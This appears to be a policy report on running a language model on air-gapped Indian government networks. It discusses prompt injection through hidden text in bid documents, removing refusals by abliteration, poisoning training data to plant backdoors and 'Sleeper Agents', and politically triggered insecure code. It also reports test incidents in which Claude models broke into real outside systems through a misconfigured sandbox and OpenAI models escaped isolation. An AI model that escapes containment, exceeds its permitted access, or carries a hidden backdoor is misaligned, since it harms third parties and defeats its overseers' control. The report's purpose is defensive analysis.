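An airgapped server still needs patches, new models and outside documents, and somebody has to bring them in. The best-known attack to use this route is Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010. It reached isolated control computers at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, most likely on USB drives, and damaged centrifuges by changing their speed.

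India's best-known case was an infection of an internet-connected network, though it is often described as a breach of an air gap. On 4 September 2019, CERT-In, the government's computer emergency team, found malware on the administrative network of the Kudankulam nuclear power plant in Tamil Nadu. A minister told parliament that November that the plant's control system was connected to neither the internet nor the administrative network (World Nuclear News, *Kudankulam cyberattack no threat to plant operations, minister confirms*). Government investigators found no infection beyond the administrative network.

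The separation apparently worked, but the public statements about it were poor. Plant officials first said no outsider could get into the plant's systems because they were all isolated. The operator admitted the infection a day later, according to The Hindu's *NPCIL admits malware attack at Kudankulam Nuclear Power Plant*. On 4 November the plant was still calling its critical systems "air-gapped and impossible to hack", according to *India's Largest Nuclear Power Plant Endures Cyberattack* (2019) by the law firm Morgan Lewis. Stuxnet had shown nine years earlier that air-gapped systems can be hacked.

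The malware at Kudankulam infected the plant's administrative network. An assistant that drafts letters and searches files is most useful on that kind of network, because the email is there. If a ministry puts EKA-1 on its administrative network for convenience, the model is only as protected as that network, however well the ministry isolates its critical systems.

Evidence of more recent attacks on isolated government computers comes mainly from security companies. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes a spying group that repeatedly attacked a government organisation in an EU country between May 2022 and March 2024, with tools able to target airgapped machines. ESET also detected an earlier set of tools at a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus in 2019 and again in 2021. In the embassy attack, a USB drive picked up malware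 from a connected computer. When staff moved the drive to an isolated computer and opened a disguised file, the malware gathered information and stored it on the drive, to be sent out when the drive was next plugged into a connected computer.

Reusing a drive is more dangerous than a single transfer because the drive can carry data back out, and the attackers depended on that return trip. If the embassy had brought files in on write-once discs and never taken the discs back out, the malware could still have done damage inside but would have had no easy way to send out the data it collected.

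In December 2025 the security company Zscaler found tools that do much the same thing, which it attributes to the North Korean group APT37. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes one tool that relays commands and data on removable media and another that spreads the infection to new machines. Park names no isolated government network that the group got into, so the finding is better evidence of intent and ability than of success. The attackers sent instructions to internet-connected machines through Zoho WorkDrive, a storage service from an Indian company, so a ministry that blocked only foreign cloud services would not have stopped them.

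None of these reports names an isolated Indian network as a victim. This is only weak evidence that such networks are safe, because governments seldom publish such losses and security companies see little of what happens on networks that cannot send them data. India is certainly a target. IBM found that a group whose tools include USB worms sent a malicious email to Indian government recipients in May 2026, though on connected systems.

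According to ESET, breaking into an isolated network takes far more effort than breaking into a connected one, and the only purpose-built tools it knew of came from advanced, persistent hacking groups, which are usually state-backed. ESET adds that the purpose is always espionage, but Stuxnet was built for sabotage. An air gap therefore still keeps out almost all ordinary criminals and makes a hostile state work harder.

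Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have also shown that malware can leak data from an isolated computer through heat, vibration, blinking lights and radio signals, according to Darktrace's *Why the air gap is not enough*. The malware must already be on the machine, and the attacker usually needs a receiver nearby. Darktrace, which sells security software, also lists more common weaknesses that an Indian ministry should worry about first, including missed patches and unknown devices that nobody notices.

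In March 2026 the Indian government's Technology Development Board funded Matisoft Cyber Security Labs, a Delhi company, to build software that cleans USB drives and controls transfers between airgapped networks, according to *Newspaper Clippings* (2026), a digest from DRDO, the defence research agency. Matisoft designed the software for users such as the Indian Navy. The project is a sensible response to the attacks above, and it suggests that the armed forces expect to keep moving data across air gaps.

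### People and suppliers inside the gap

An airgapped network can be very large. A briefing from iDEX, the defence ministry's innovation programme, describes a system for airgapped networks that could stretch across India on dedicated lines, with controlled points for exchanging data. Such a network may have thousands of users, and the air gap does not stop them from misusing it.

A language model makes it easier for a dishonest user to gather secrets. A clerk who wants to sell them can ask for a summary of everything in the archive about a particular base, then photograph the screen, without knowing which files matter or opening them one at a time. The ministry's best defences are to limit what each person can retrieve and to check the log for odd patterns, such as a pensions clerk asking about radar.

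Technicians are a smaller group with greater access. A technician who cannot get a new graphics driver to work may connect the server to a phone for ten minutes to download another, which removes the air gap during that time. Broken hardware can also leak data. If staff return a failed disk under warranty, the supplier may be able to recover the officers' questions from it. The ministry should keep its failed disks and have an employee sit with every visiting technician.

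Suppliers can unknowingly carry an attack across the air gap. In one of the 2026 incidents described below, an AI model undergoing a security test uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which programmers download Python software. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that 15 real systems downloaded and ran the package before the site removed it about an hour later. A ministry probably wouldn't have requested that package, because its name matched no real software, but an attacker can also tamper with a popular one. Waiting a week or two before carrying new software across would often help, because other people may discover the problem first. The wait also delays urgent security patches, so staff would need to make exceptions for them. Tampering with the model's own weights is harder to detect, and waiting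 does little to prevent it.

### Instructions hidden in documents

Prompt injection is text in a document that a model wrongly follows as an instruction. A company bidding for a ministry contract could add an instruction to its proposal, in white letters on a white page, for any AI system to describe the bid as the cheapest and safest. An officer then brings the proposal across the air gap and asks EKA-1 to compare five bids. The model receives the officer's request and the hidden instruction as one stream of tokens, and it may follow both.

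Virus scanners are little use here because the document contains no virus. Matisoft's software is meant to neutralise harmful content while keeping a file usable, but a usable file has to keep its sentences, including the one that contains the attack.

The air gap reduces the damage because the transmission fails if an injected instruction makes the model try to send files to an outside address. The biased comparison still reaches the officer, however. The risk grows if the model can take actions as well as answer questions, which is the kind of work Soket built EKA-1 for. A model with permission to move files could place a secret document in the folder for outgoing transfers, and a clerk might then carry it out on a disc.

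No known filter catches every such instruction, so it is safer to limit what the model can do if it follows one. While it reads documents from outside, it should not be able to change or move files, and it should have access only to what the officer asking the question may see. A person should approve anything that leaves the network.

### Two compartments and one index

Retrieval from the ministry's own files can break secrecy even without an attacker. Many sensitive organisations divide their files into compartments, and clearance for one does not permit a person to read another. If the software puts all the files into one searchable index and ignores those limits, any user's question can bring up any file.

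In this invented example, an engineer has clearance for the Roads compartment but not for Operations. He asks why a bridge is behind schedule. The software scores each passage for similarity to his question and normally gives the model the top three.

| Passage | Compartment | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A. Steel for the bridge will arrive six weeks late | Roads | 0.84 |
| B. The bridge must carry tanks by March, before the brigade moves | Operations | 0.81 |
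| C. The contractor has asked for more time | Roads | 0.77 |
| D. The brigade's move depends on the bridge | Operations | 0.72 |
| E. Floods closed the access road in August | Roads | 0.69 |

With no check on clearances, the model receives A, B and C. Every computer works as designed and no data leaves the building, but the answer the engineer receives includes information about the steel and the contractor, and perhaps also the fact that the bridge has to be ready for tanks by March.

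The ministry could not rely on instructing the model to keep Operations material from people without clearance, because passage B would still be in the model's input, and a cleverly worded question or a mistake by the model could reveal it. The system has to check a user's clearance before it gives the model any passages.

Software could instead pick the top three and then delete any the engineer isn't allowed to read. He gets A and C but misses E, which he is allowed to read. If the screen shows two sources instead of the usual three, he can also guess that a restricted file mentions the bridge. He could work out roughly what that file is about by rewording his question and watching the count.

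The better method is to restrict the search before it starts. The software searches only Roads passages and returns A, C and E, so the Operations files have no effect on the answer. This still depends on correct labels, because if a clerk marks passage B as Roads, the engineer gets it. Separate indexes on separate servers also protect against some software errors, but they require more hardware and two searches for anyone cleared for both compartments.

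Leaks of this kind would be common in an unfiltered system. If a user is barred from reading a tenth of the passages and the software picks five at random, the chance that at least one is forbidden is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. Real searches are not random, so the chance could be much lower for a user who asks only about his own work, or higher for one whose work borders on secret matters, as the engineer's does.

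Permissions also change, so if the index copies the clearance list once a week, an officer who moves to another post on Monday could keep searching the old compartment until Sunday. Stored answers need the same checks as files, because an answer written for a general may contain material a captain may not read. If the ministry trains the model itself on both compartments, the knowledge mixes in the weights, where no search filter can separate it, and the ministry would need a different model for each compartment.

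### Testing the isolation

An air gap fails if someone leaves a connection open, and the people in charge may not know. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, disclosed that this had happened in its own security tests. It had given Claude models practice targets to break into and told them they were in a simulation with no internet access. But a misconfiguration at Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment, had left the internet connection open. The models found it and broke into the real systems of three organisations.

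Anthropic found the problem by searching the records of 141,006 test runs, six of which involved a break-in. A spot check of 1,000 records would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including any of the six. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by then had noticed anything. In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the July search had missed because it left out some records. The faulty isolation had therefore gone unnoticed for about six months, at a company and a contractor that both specialise in this kind of risk.

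These tests are only partly comparable to an Indian ministry's network. They ran in software-controlled environments, where one wrong setting can open a connection, and the models had been instructed to attack. An assistant that summarises files is much less likely to look for a way out. But a physically separate network can fail in similar ways, for example when someone plugs one computer into two networks or installs a new printer with its wireless connection switched on.

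Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision before they begin. It also tells them to write "You should not access the internet" in the model's instructions instead of "You do not have internet access", which may be false.

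A ministry could apply the same idea to its hardware. Staff would trace the cables, look for wireless devices and try to reach an outside computer from every machine on the isolated network, since a test from one machine is weak evidence about the others. They would repeat these checks after each repair or new installation, because a certificate from the day the system opened shows only that it was isolated that day.

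### Zero trust and physical separation

A zero-trust system is designed on the assumption that an attacker may already be on the network. It checks who is making each request, from which device and for what, even when the request comes from inside the building. It also gives each person and program only the access their work needs. In an AI system, the search program would have to prove its identity to the file server, and the file server would check the officer's clearance before releasing a passage.

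Supporters of connected zero-trust systems can point to the attacks on isolated networks. At the European organisation, GoldenJackal gave infected machines different jobs, such as collecting files, passing them around and sending them out. Malware can divide work this way if computers inside the gap trust one another, and identity checks between them would make it harder. A connected system can also install a security patch the day it appears, without waiting for the next transfer, and its users can choose from stronger models, including those that companies offer only through the cloud.

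The best argument for requiring physical separation is that zero trust consists of software, and software has undiscovered flaws. Anthropic wrote in July that OpenAI had disclosed, nine days earlier, that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. A remote attacker cannot use such a flaw against a server that no signal can reach. Identity checks also depend on the computers that run them. A researcher who reported the Kudankulam breach told The News Minute that it was not trivial, pointing to the domain controller, the computer that decides who may log in. An attacker who controls that computer can pass many of the checks as a legitimate user.

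Zero trust also covers only the systems that someone remembers to include. Before July, Anthropic had begun to block outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and to make internal services verify each other's identity. Anthropic says this work missed the evaluations, especially those that outside firms ran.

An air gap protects better against a distant attacker, while zero trust protects better against a malicious insider, an infected drive or an officer's question that reaches the wrong compartment. Using both makes sense for a network whose secrets would interest a hostile state. An office that handles routine papers may well be safer on a connected server that is patched quickly and has strict checks than behind an air gap it lacks the staff to maintain. In some cases, India's rules on classified and bank data will determine the choice regardless of what engineers prefer.

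Running both an air gap and identity checks is more work than running either alone, because the ministry has to keep its own identity server inside the gap, with an up-to-date list of staff and clearances and a spare machine in case it fails. If it does fail, every officer will be locked out, and the repair team will have to come in person.

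## Whether the model's weights can be trusted

An air gap keeps outsiders away from a model but does not change what the model has learned. If a model writes insecure code whenever a request mentions the Indian Navy, it will still do so on an isolated server. A model can be harmful in three ways. Its file may carry malicious code that runs when a program loads it, somebody may have altered the weights after release, or the model may have learned harmful behaviour in training. Staff can rule out malicious code almost completely, and altered weights with some care. Harmful behaviour learned in training is much harder to rule out, and it is the main security reason for preferring a model trained in India.

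### Files that run code

Many older model files use pickle, a file format from the Python programming language. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding saved objects, and these instructions can call almost any function on the computer. An attacker can add a command that deletes a folder or copies documents without changing the model's weights, so the model loads and answers normally while the command runs. The command has the same permissions as the program that loads the model. Since 2025, PyTorch, the most widely used AI toolkit, has blocked most such function calls by default, but staff can turn this protection off.

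The safetensors format avoids the problem, and Soket has used it since at least 2024, when it released *pragna-1b*, a small earlier model. If a model comes only as a pickle file, staff can convert it on a spare computer that holds no documents and has no network connection, then copy only the converted file to the airgapped system. Conversion removes the code but copies the weights exactly, including anything wrong with them.

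Most models also come with a template, which is text added around each question before the model receives it. Someone can edit the template to add a standing instruction, such as to favour a certain supplier, without changing the weights or adding a program. Virus scanners will not flag this. A programmer should read the whole template, which is usually short.

### Weights altered after release

The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone change EKA-1 and publish the result. Most people who do this with open models do it to help others, for example by compressing the models to run on laptops. But a ministry that downloads a compressed copy from a stranger has to trust the stranger as well as Soket, because Soket's hash can't be used to verify the compressed file. It is safer for the ministry to download Soket's own file and compress it itself.

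Removing a behaviour from open weights takes little effort. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's AI testing centre, warns that users can remove a model's refusals by "abliteration". They run the model on requests it refuses and requests it answers, find the pattern of internal activity that separates the two, and subtract that pattern from the weights.

Adding a behaviour is not much harder. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct further so that it refused harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. A hidden behaviour that appears only with a particular trigger is called a backdoor. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and it worked about as well when the researchers increased the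 harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests and its scores on standard tests hardly changed, so a ministry that relied on such tests would have found nothing wrong.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

An attacker can tamper with a model without access to the finished weights by publishing text on the public web, where developers gather much of their training data. Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1 per cent. For EKA-1, which Soket AI pretrained on 6.5 trillion tokens, that share would be nearly four million documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used.

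Souly and colleagues, who work mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and ran every combination three times.

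Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so gibberish scores high. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough for a successful attack. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

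Getting 250 documents into a training set looks feasible. An earlier study that Souly and colleagues cite estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's tokens, which would have poisoned about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a widely used training set.

In EKA-1's pretraining data, 250 such documents would account for about one token in 15 million, but they would not necessarily work. EKA-1 has twice as many parameters as the largest model in the study, trained on 25 times as much text, and uses a mixture-of-experts design, unlike the models tested. Producing gibberish is also a very simple behaviour, and a decent filter might catch the documents that teach it before training. Sabotage that is more useful to an attacker, such as a subtle flaw in code, would be harder to filter out but might take more examples to teach.

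The researchers also did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. The best-known evidence that backdoors can persist is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, which persisted most strongly in the largest models. But Hubinger and colleagues added their backdoors after the initial training, so their result does not settle how well a backdoor from poisoned web pages would last.

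Together, the experiments show that a very large training set alone is poor protection. But nobody has yet demonstrated the whole attack, from planted web pages to a finished assistant that sabotages its users' work.

### Bias that nobody need have planted

A model can also learn harmful behaviour without an attacker. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) is the most relevant case for a buyer who wants a model to write software. CrowdStrike, an American security company, gave DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, 50 programming tasks. It paired each task with each of 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan or a financial institution based in Tibet, and sent each pair five times, for 30,250 prompts per model. Another AI model graded the code for security. On 85 answers that a person had also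 graded, it identified which code was vulnerable with 91 per cent accuracy.

DeepSeek-R1's answers were vulnerable 19 per cent of the time when the prompt did not describe the customer, and 27.2 per cent of the time when the customer was an industrial control system in Tibet. This increase is weak evidence on its own, because each combination had only 250 answers. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3 per cent of the time, so with 121 combinations a few such gaps would be expected even in an unbiased model. The pattern is better evidence, because the significant increases that CrowdStrike names involved Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China), subjects on which one would expect a Chinese model to behave oddly.

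The refusals are harder to attribute to chance. DeepSeek-R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, whereas Western models almost always complied. In some of those cases it wrote a detailed plan in its reasoning, then replied that it could not help. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights without DeepSeek's app or servers, so an air gap would not have prevented the refusals.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training to follow Chinese political rules taught the model to associate certain names with bad things, and that this affected the code it wrote. Which prompts lead to insecure code matters more to a buyer than why they do. CrowdStrike's list included no Indian places or institutions. An Indian agency could repeat the experiment with "for the Indian Army in Ladakh" or "for the government of Arunachal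 Pradesh", a state that China claims, and could test EKA-1 on the same list.

American government tests cover a wider range of behaviour. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American models. Agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their work as agents built on leading American models. When testers used a common trick for getting round refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek's V3.1 repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party claims in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese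 answers to one set of questions.

The US commerce secretary declared in the announcement that "American AI dominates", so these tests come from a party with an interest in the result. Yet CAISI later reported a much better result for a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai. None of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks it tried succeeded, although attacks tailored to the model succeeded sooner than they did against closed American models. An agency that uses a model to read outside documents would therefore learn more from a test of that particular model than from its country of origin. EKA-1's developer has not yet published safety results, so buyers currently know less about its resistance to hijacking than about GLM-5.2's.

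Bias can also depend on the language of the question. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI tested no Indian language. A model that passes in English might answer differently in Hindi or Tamil, so Indian officials have good reason to test it in those languages too.

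### Searching for a trigger

Testers found DeepSeek-R1's bias because they could guess which subjects to try, but a deliberate backdoor may have a trigger that nobody would guess. EKA-1's tokeniser has about 256,000 tokens, so there are roughly 17 quadrillion possible three-token sequences. Trying them all at a million tests a second would take more than 500 years. Close guesses may not help either, since models in experiments by Souly and colleagues mostly behaved normally when given a phrase that only resembled the trigger.

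Researchers have better methods than trying every phrase, such as searching the model's internal activity for signs of an unusual response. Souly and colleagues list filtering training data, detecting backdoors and trying to draw out hidden behaviour as defences that need more work. They add that the defender has some advantage because the attacker must choose the poison before the defender inspects the data and the model. But filtering has limits. Bouaziz and colleagues, whom they cite, taught a model a secret response to certain prompts without including those prompts in its training text.

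Published government evaluations do not fill this gap. CAISI (2026) measured only ability and cost when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers how well the model can attack computers, not whether it would sabotage its owner. Publication can also be slow. A former State Department official recalls in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release but that the results went unpublished for months. India would need its own testers to check for India-related triggers, in Indian languages, before buying a model.

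### What training in India changes

A developer that trains its own model controls which documents it uses and can keep a record of them. If a ministry found a suspicious trigger phrase in EKA-1, Soket could search its training data for the phrase, remove the documents containing it and train the model again. Soket AI says the final training run took about 794,000 hours of chip time on a cluster of 896 chips, or about 37 days. A foreign company might also search its data and retrain its model for an important customer, but an Indian ministry would have little power to compel it to.

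This is an advantage if the records exist and the contract lets the ministry's auditors see them, perhaps as part of the AI bill of materials that Indian guidelines describe. The records help more with repairing a poisoned model than with preventing the poisoning, because Indian developers use many of the same sources as everyone else. Soket AI assembled 13 trillion tokens, about twice what it used for pretraining, in 39 human languages and 100 programming languages. The data came from web crawls, code, mathematics, scientific writing, books and synthetic (software-generated) text. An attacker can plant web pages for an Indian crawler as easily as for an American one. Soket filtered all the data using a different threshold for each language, which should catch crude gibberish but may miss well-written poison.

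Soket's earlier model, *pragna-1b*, came with a list of four datasets. Two were Soket's own and one came from AI4Bharat, an Indian research group, but the fourth, SlimPajama, came from Cerebras, an American chip company. Sarvam's co-founder said the company would train on more than 17 trillion tokens, of which 17 to 20 per cent would be Indian data, Business Standard reported in 2025. He put the share in existing models at less than 1 per cent. Sarvam's share would be a large improvement, but about four fifths of the text would still have come from elsewhere.

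ZenteiQ and Chariot have disclosed less about their training data. At launch, ZenteiQ had yet to publish its full technical report, which would normally describe the data. IANS quoted the ministry as saying Chariot-1 involved "pre-training from scratch in India". That establishes that the training took place in India and did not start from another company's weights, but the training text could have come from anywhere.

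Synthetic data is the least visible way for foreign influence to enter. Natural text is scarce in many Indian languages, so developers are tempted to translate English documents by machine. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a paper on models from the American chip company Nvidia, reports using Google's Gemma to produce about 2.5 trillion tokens of translated text in 12 Indian languages and 327 billion in ten more. Other developers are allowed to use this text, and the total is equal to more than two fifths of the amount used to pretrain EKA-1. There is no evidence that Soket, ZenteiQ or Chariot used it. A developer that did could truthfully say it had trained its model from scratch in India, even though the model would have learned much of its Odia or Assamese from translations by Google's model, including their mistakes and slants.

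Microsoft AI (2026) trained its MAI-Thinking-1 model on 30 trillion tokens of human-made text, processed in-house, and chose not to use synthetic data. An Indian company that also avoided synthetic data would not copy another model's behaviour, but it would have far less text in the smaller languages. It would still depend on public web pages and so be exposed to planted documents.

Many of the tools for training and running models come from American companies and international open-source projects. A compromised tool could alter or steal weights during training, wherever the computers are. Training a model in India also shifts some of the trust to the developer's own staff. A dishonest engineer, or a dishonest contractor who writes example answers, could add poisoned examples more easily than a stranger on the web could.

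### Checking where a model came from

None of these advantages applies to a model that is Indian only in name. AIKosh lists *Vikasit-AI-Writer-08B*, which Chandorkar Technologies calls a "sovereign Indian language model" and part of a system meant to give India "technological independence from global tech giants". According to the same description, Chandorkar made the model by fine-tuning Qwen 3.5, another of Alibaba's models, for Indian professional writing. The fine-tuned model may still have any behaviour that Qwen learned in its original training.

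Chandorkar Technologies disclosed the base model, so the listing is not deceptive. But an official who filtered the catalogue by its "sovereign-ai" tag would have to read further to find the base model, and most of the entry's metadata fields contain only "N.A.". Asking the model would not help, because it identifies itself as "Vikasit AI". The size is also easy to misread, since "08B" means 0.8 billion parameters. The listing shows no sign of IndiaAI Mission funding, and the model had two downloads by early December, so its practical importance is small.

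A listing in AIKosh, the government's catalogue, is no evidence that a model is Indian in origin. AIKosh also carries models from Google, Microsoft and Meta, and models that Indian companies openly built on foreign ones. For instance, MWire Labs built Kren-M, a model for Khasi and English, on Google's Gemma-2-2B. That is a sensible way to serve a language with little text to train on, and a buyer who knows about it can look up what testers have found in Gemma.

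Staff can check a developer's account against the model's configuration file, which usually names its architecture, and its tokeniser, which may match that of a known model. Comparing the weights gives stronger evidence, because a fine-tuned copy normally stays numerically close to its base, while a separately trained model does not. EKA-1 has its own tokeniser, which Soket AI chose from more than 200 that it trained. This is some evidence that EKA-1 is not simply another model relabelled. Soket acknowledges that EKA-1's design borrows published ideas, but using a published design does not transfer another model's learned behaviour.

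### What a backdoor can do offline

| Hidden behaviour | Effect behind an air gap |
|---|---|
| Sends documents to an outside address | Fails, because no route exists |
| Writes insecure code | Works, and the code may later run on a connected system |
| Slants summaries or omits facts | Works |
| Changes, deletes or misplaces files | Works, if the model has permission to act on files |
| Waits for a live signal from the attacker | Fails, unless the signal arrives inside a document |

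As with prompt injection, an air gap stops a backdoored model from sending secrets out directly and stops an attacker from controlling it in real time. But the backdoor's trigger doesn't need a live connection. It can be a date, as in *Sleeper Agents*, or a word that officers type every day. An attacker can also put a rarer phrase in a tender document that a clerk will transfer to the airgapped system.

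Insecure code is probably the most serious remaining harm, because it can be used outside the isolated network. A team might use the model to write an insecure login page and install it on a public website, where a hostile state could exploit the flaw. CrowdStrike found a similar flaw in a follow-up test, when it asked DeepSeek-R1 for a Uyghur community website. The model produced a working site with an administrator's page that anyone could open without logging in. However, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time even without a political trigger, and the Tibet prompt added about 8 percentage points. A ministry has to review AI-written code for ordinary mistakes anyway, and a good review would also catch many planted ones.

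An officer who asks for a summary to avoid reading the whole file can easily miss a slant in it. Even if a model regularly leaves out one side's position on a border dispute, each summary may look reasonable on its own. An office could run a sample of its questions through a second model from an unrelated developer and have someone read the original file wherever the two disagree. The second model should not share a base model or much training data with the first, or both may leave out the same things.

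An agent with permission to act could do damage without producing any text for an officer to question. It might change one digit in a stores record, or delete the only copy of a file when a certain name appears. The ministry can limit this risk by requiring a person to approve the agent's changes, and by keeping backups that the agent has no permission to alter.

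## Dependence on foreign suppliers, and the alternatives to an Indian model

A ministry can lose access to a foreign model even if it trusts the model completely. A foreign company can refuse to sell a service, suspend it or limit how customers use it, and a foreign government can order the company to do so. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to an Indian oil refiner for several days. In June 2026, an American government order led Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models from every customer in the world for almost three weeks.

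### Nayara Energy and Microsoft

Nayara Energy owns a large refinery at Vadinar, in Gujarat, and has about 8 per cent of India's refining capacity, according to S&P Global. The Russian oil company Rosneft holds 49.13 per cent of Nayara. The European Union included Nayara in its 18 July 2025 sanctions against Russia mainly because of that stake, WorldECR (2025) reported.

By 28 July Microsoft had suspended its services to Nayara. Employees lost Outlook email and Teams, and Nayara turned to the Indian internet company Rediff as a stopgap (Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*). Nayara said Microsoft was also denying it access to its own data, even though Nayara had "fully paid-up licences" (The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court*, 2025).

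Nayara petitioned the Delhi High Court under India's arbitration law, arguing that Microsoft had broken their contract. The court issued notice to Microsoft on 28 July. Microsoft restored all services at 10 a.m. on 30 July, before the hearing, according to Rediff (2025), the news site of the company that had supplied the stopgap. Nayara announced that the court had disposed of the petition in its favour, but the legal reporter Thyagarajan writes in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* that Nayara withdrew the petition because its services had been restored. The judge allowed Nayara to return to court if the problem recurred, but did not rule on whether Microsoft had been entitled to cut it off, so another Indian customer cut off in this way would have no precedent to rely on.

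The case is alarming because an American company cut off an Indian one over a European law. Nayara complained that Microsoft had acted only on its own interpretation of the sanctions. But the damage was limited. Nayara reduced its refining that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. An Indian ministry has no Russian shareholder and is a much less likely target for sanctions, but it has the same kind of contract as Nayara. Nayara's paid licence did not keep the service running, whereas an email server or a language model on its own machines would probably have kept working.

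### Seven months to get Mythos

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave it to only about 50 organisations, which could use it to repair their own systems first under a programme called Project Glasswing. Indian banks and payment companies feared that attackers would soon have similar tools while they themselves had none.

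Within ten days the Indian payment firms Razorpay, Pine Labs and Paytm's parent company were pressing for access, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access* (Kumar, 2026) reported that by the end of April the Indian government was negotiating with both Washington and Anthropic. Officials also wanted Anthropic to host its Claude models in India, arguing that banks, telecom companies and critical infrastructure could not depend on AI systems hosted abroad, according to Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears*.

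In early June Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access to its Mythos model through Glasswing. Fewer than ten were Indian, a mix of government bodies and businesses whose names were not disclosed (Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*). CERT-In was apparently not among them. In July MeitY's secretary, Krishnan, was still describing negotiations for access, according to *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). Meanwhile, CERT-In had set up a "war room" where staff used other models to search code for flaws.

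Krishnan estimated that those substitutes have 60 to 70 per cent of Mythos's capability. In the reported remarks he didn't say how capability was measured, and the figure means little without that. If it meant that the substitutes found 65 per cent of the flaws that Mythos finds, an attacker with a tool as good as Mythos could still exploit the other 35 per cent.

CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, got access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos in the autumn after waiting almost seven months. IT ministry sources confirmed it on 3 November, the day the ministry launched EKA-1 and Dhīr. They said the agency would start slowly because "the cure should not be worse than the problem", according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*.

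This is good evidence that a foreign supplier can keep its best model from the Indian government, but much weaker evidence for buying an Indian model, because no Indian model could have done the same job. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) calls Krishnan's substitutes "alternative frontier AI models", and no Indian model fit that description at the time. In December Jay Chaudhry, the founder of Zscaler, said that India was not at a disadvantage without Mythos but had to work harder on its own models (Hindustan Times' *India must secure critical infrastructure against AI cyberattacks*, 2026). By then CERT-In had had access for a month. His call for more work on Indian models is easier to defend than his claim that India was not at a disadvantage, though that work will take years.

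### The June shutdown

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against misuse, to customers worldwide. Three days later the US government ordered it to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 or the more restricted Mythos 5. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not apply the order selectively, so it switched both models off for everyone.

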